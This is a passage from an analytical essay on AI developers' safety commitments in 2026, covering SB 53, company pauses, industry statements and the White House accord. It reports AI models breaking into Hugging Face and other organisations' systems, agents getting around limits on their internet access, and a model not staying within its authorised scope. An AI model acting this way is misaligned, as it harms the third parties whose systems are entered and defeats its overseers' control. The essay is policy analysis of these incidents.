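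The year's most serious incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, also exposed a gap in SB 53. Under the law, a developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade oversight in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody would have to be reported only if it involved such deception. The gap results partly from the late amendments, which limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

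OpenAI itself asked California to close part of this gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company had opposed the bill before it passed. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would make developers monitor models in training or testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security. A company that asks for a stricter version of a law it once opposed adds to the norm's concordance. But OpenAI made the request after its own models had caused the problem, and its proposal concerned monitoring and security rather than when a company must stop.

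### Who reacted, and to what

Some of the pressure on developers came from their own staff. In July 2026 employees issued the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested, a sacrifice that makes his protest more credible than signing a letter would have. California now forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and Illinois will do so from January 2027, which should make it easier for staff to speak out. New York dropped a similar protection from its bill.

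Several official inquiries also became public that autumn. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October, New York's city council questioned people from the AI companies and recently departed employees about the risks.

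The FTC's investigation and Hawley's inquiry were not clearly responses to broken safety commitments. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure did not prompt it. Hawley's inquiry did concern the break-in, but people would object to breaking into another company's systems even if no developer had ever published a safety framework. The inquiry is therefore evidence that developers will have to answer for damage, but much weaker evidence about whether they will have to answer for weakening a safety commitment.

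The best test of the norm's strength is whether companies were penalised for weakening their safety frameworks, and no penalty is visible. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, five months after the company dropped its unconditional pause commitment. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. These figures are limited evidence, because either company might have done even better with a stricter framework and customers mostly buy models for other reasons. But there is no record of anything like the delays and diplomatic trouble that the United States faced when it used torture. Critics wrote about the weakened frameworks, but no government, large customer or investor is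 known to have withdrawn anything because of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The companies' behaviour in August and September 2026 is harder to reconcile with a declining norm. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Axios reported on them in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press covered OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the shelved release.

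| Made public | What stopped | For how long | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August, OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Not stated | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach its Critical cyber level |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same review of controls |
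| 31 August, Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests |
| By 25 September, OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | Agents had got around limits on their internet access |
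| 28 September, OpenAI | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

Accounts of the September pause differ on its cause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

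OpenAI's framework played some part in August, when the company announced restrictions on Astra and said that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to halt at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is the closest that any developer has publicly come to applying a written duty to stop. But OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, before it named Astra as a Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI followed its rule if adequate safeguards were ready by the end of August, but outsiders have mostly OpenAI's word that they were.

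Anthropic's pause looks discretionary, since neither of the two promises to delay that remained in its policy covered accidents during tests. The reported reasons for OpenAI's September decisions were also failures of control, not a capability threshold in its framework. These pauses served the purpose of the duty to stop, because each company halted something it could not yet do safely. But apart from the August restrictions on Astra, they are hard to connect to a written rule.

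The 2026 pauses also bear on the argument that competition makes it impossible for one developer to stop alone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September even though Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon during the pause. OpenAI could do this because it already had an earlier version of Astra on sale, and a company without a strong current model might have chosen differently. The episode shows that a leading developer can hold back a model for weeks while its rivals continue, but not that one would do so for a year.

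### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what others did. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

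The essay fits the reasoning behind version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, because doing so would barely weaken its competitive position, and leave slowing down to collective agreement. Embedded evaluators would strengthen the duty to test and disclose, though admitting them would not give them the power to stop anything. They could also make later pauses easier to judge, because someone outside management would know why work had stopped.

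Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Amodei wanted collective restraint because companies find it hard to stop alone, but Zuckerberg treated Meta's delay as a reason it was unnecessary. Neither claimed that developers may release models they cannot make safe, so they disagree about how to apply the duty to stop. President Trump was more dismissive. Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

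Two weeks later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to CSIS, his administration had also settled for a voluntary arrangement in June, when it considered reviewing powerful models before release.

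The accord counts as concordance, because a government hostile to regulation and six leading companies publicly accepted that developers need controls and outside scrutiny. All six companies except xAI had already signed the White House commitments of 2023. The provisions reported so far do not include a duty to stop, and Trump had said days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord's effect will depend on whether the companies let their auditors publish unfavourable findings, and on whether anyone reacts if the companies do not.

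### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic may have paused because they felt bound by the duty to stop, but each pause has simpler explanations. A company whose agents can escape a test environment has a security problem that may damage its own systems, so prudence alone would lead it to stop and fix it. The company also faces possible lawsuits and investigations, in which continuing as before would look bad. It also has a reputation to protect, particularly if, like OpenAI, it is seeking investment.

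Finnemore and Sikkink count self-interested compliance as compliance, but the motive matters for predicting what a company will do when a dangerous model has caused no embarrassment and a rival is about to overtake it.

A pause after a public incident says little about this, because nearly every explanation predicts it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company accepts the duty to stop and that it is only protecting itself. If a company that accepts the duty would pause after a public incident with a probability of 90%, and a merely self-protective company with a probability of 80%, then seeing the pause raises the observer's confidence that the company accepts the duty from 50% to

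0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

Now suppose the company holds back a model before anything has gone wrong in public. If the probabilities of that are 50% and 10%, the observer's confidence rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%

The numbers are invented, but they show why the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than the August pauses. OpenAI reportedly shelved the model because of an internal test result, which it could have kept quiet. But it did so during a Senate inquiry and a federal investigation, when another accident would have been unusually damaging to the company. Meta's delay of Muse may be even better evidence if the company faced no comparable scrutiny, but the main source for it is Zuckerberg's own account.

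Other evidence would help to separate the motives. If companies paused because of legal exposure, they should pause less readily once investigations close or where no law applies. If they paused to protect their reputations, they should announce their pauses widely and resume when attention fades, whether or not the safeguards have improved. If they paused out of prudence, they would fix their own systems but have little reason to hold back a model that was safe to operate but that criminals could misuse against other people. If they accepted the duty, they would hold back such a model too. Companies without an incident of their own would also pause when they had the same weakness, and executives would describe pausing as something they owed to others. Internal records, which embedded evaluators might see, could show whether the order to pause came from a safety body applying a written rule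 or from lawyers and security engineers.

Both companies paused after loosening their written commitments. Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, and OpenAI did so in April 2025 by adding its competitor clause, although it kept its rule for Critical models. A company can evidently pause without an unconditional commitment to do so, and dropping such a commitment does not prove that it never will. But the companies decided for themselves why and for how long to pause, and continuing would have broken few written promises. The old pause commitment was meant for cases in which a company would rather continue, and it is unclear whether 2026 included such a case.
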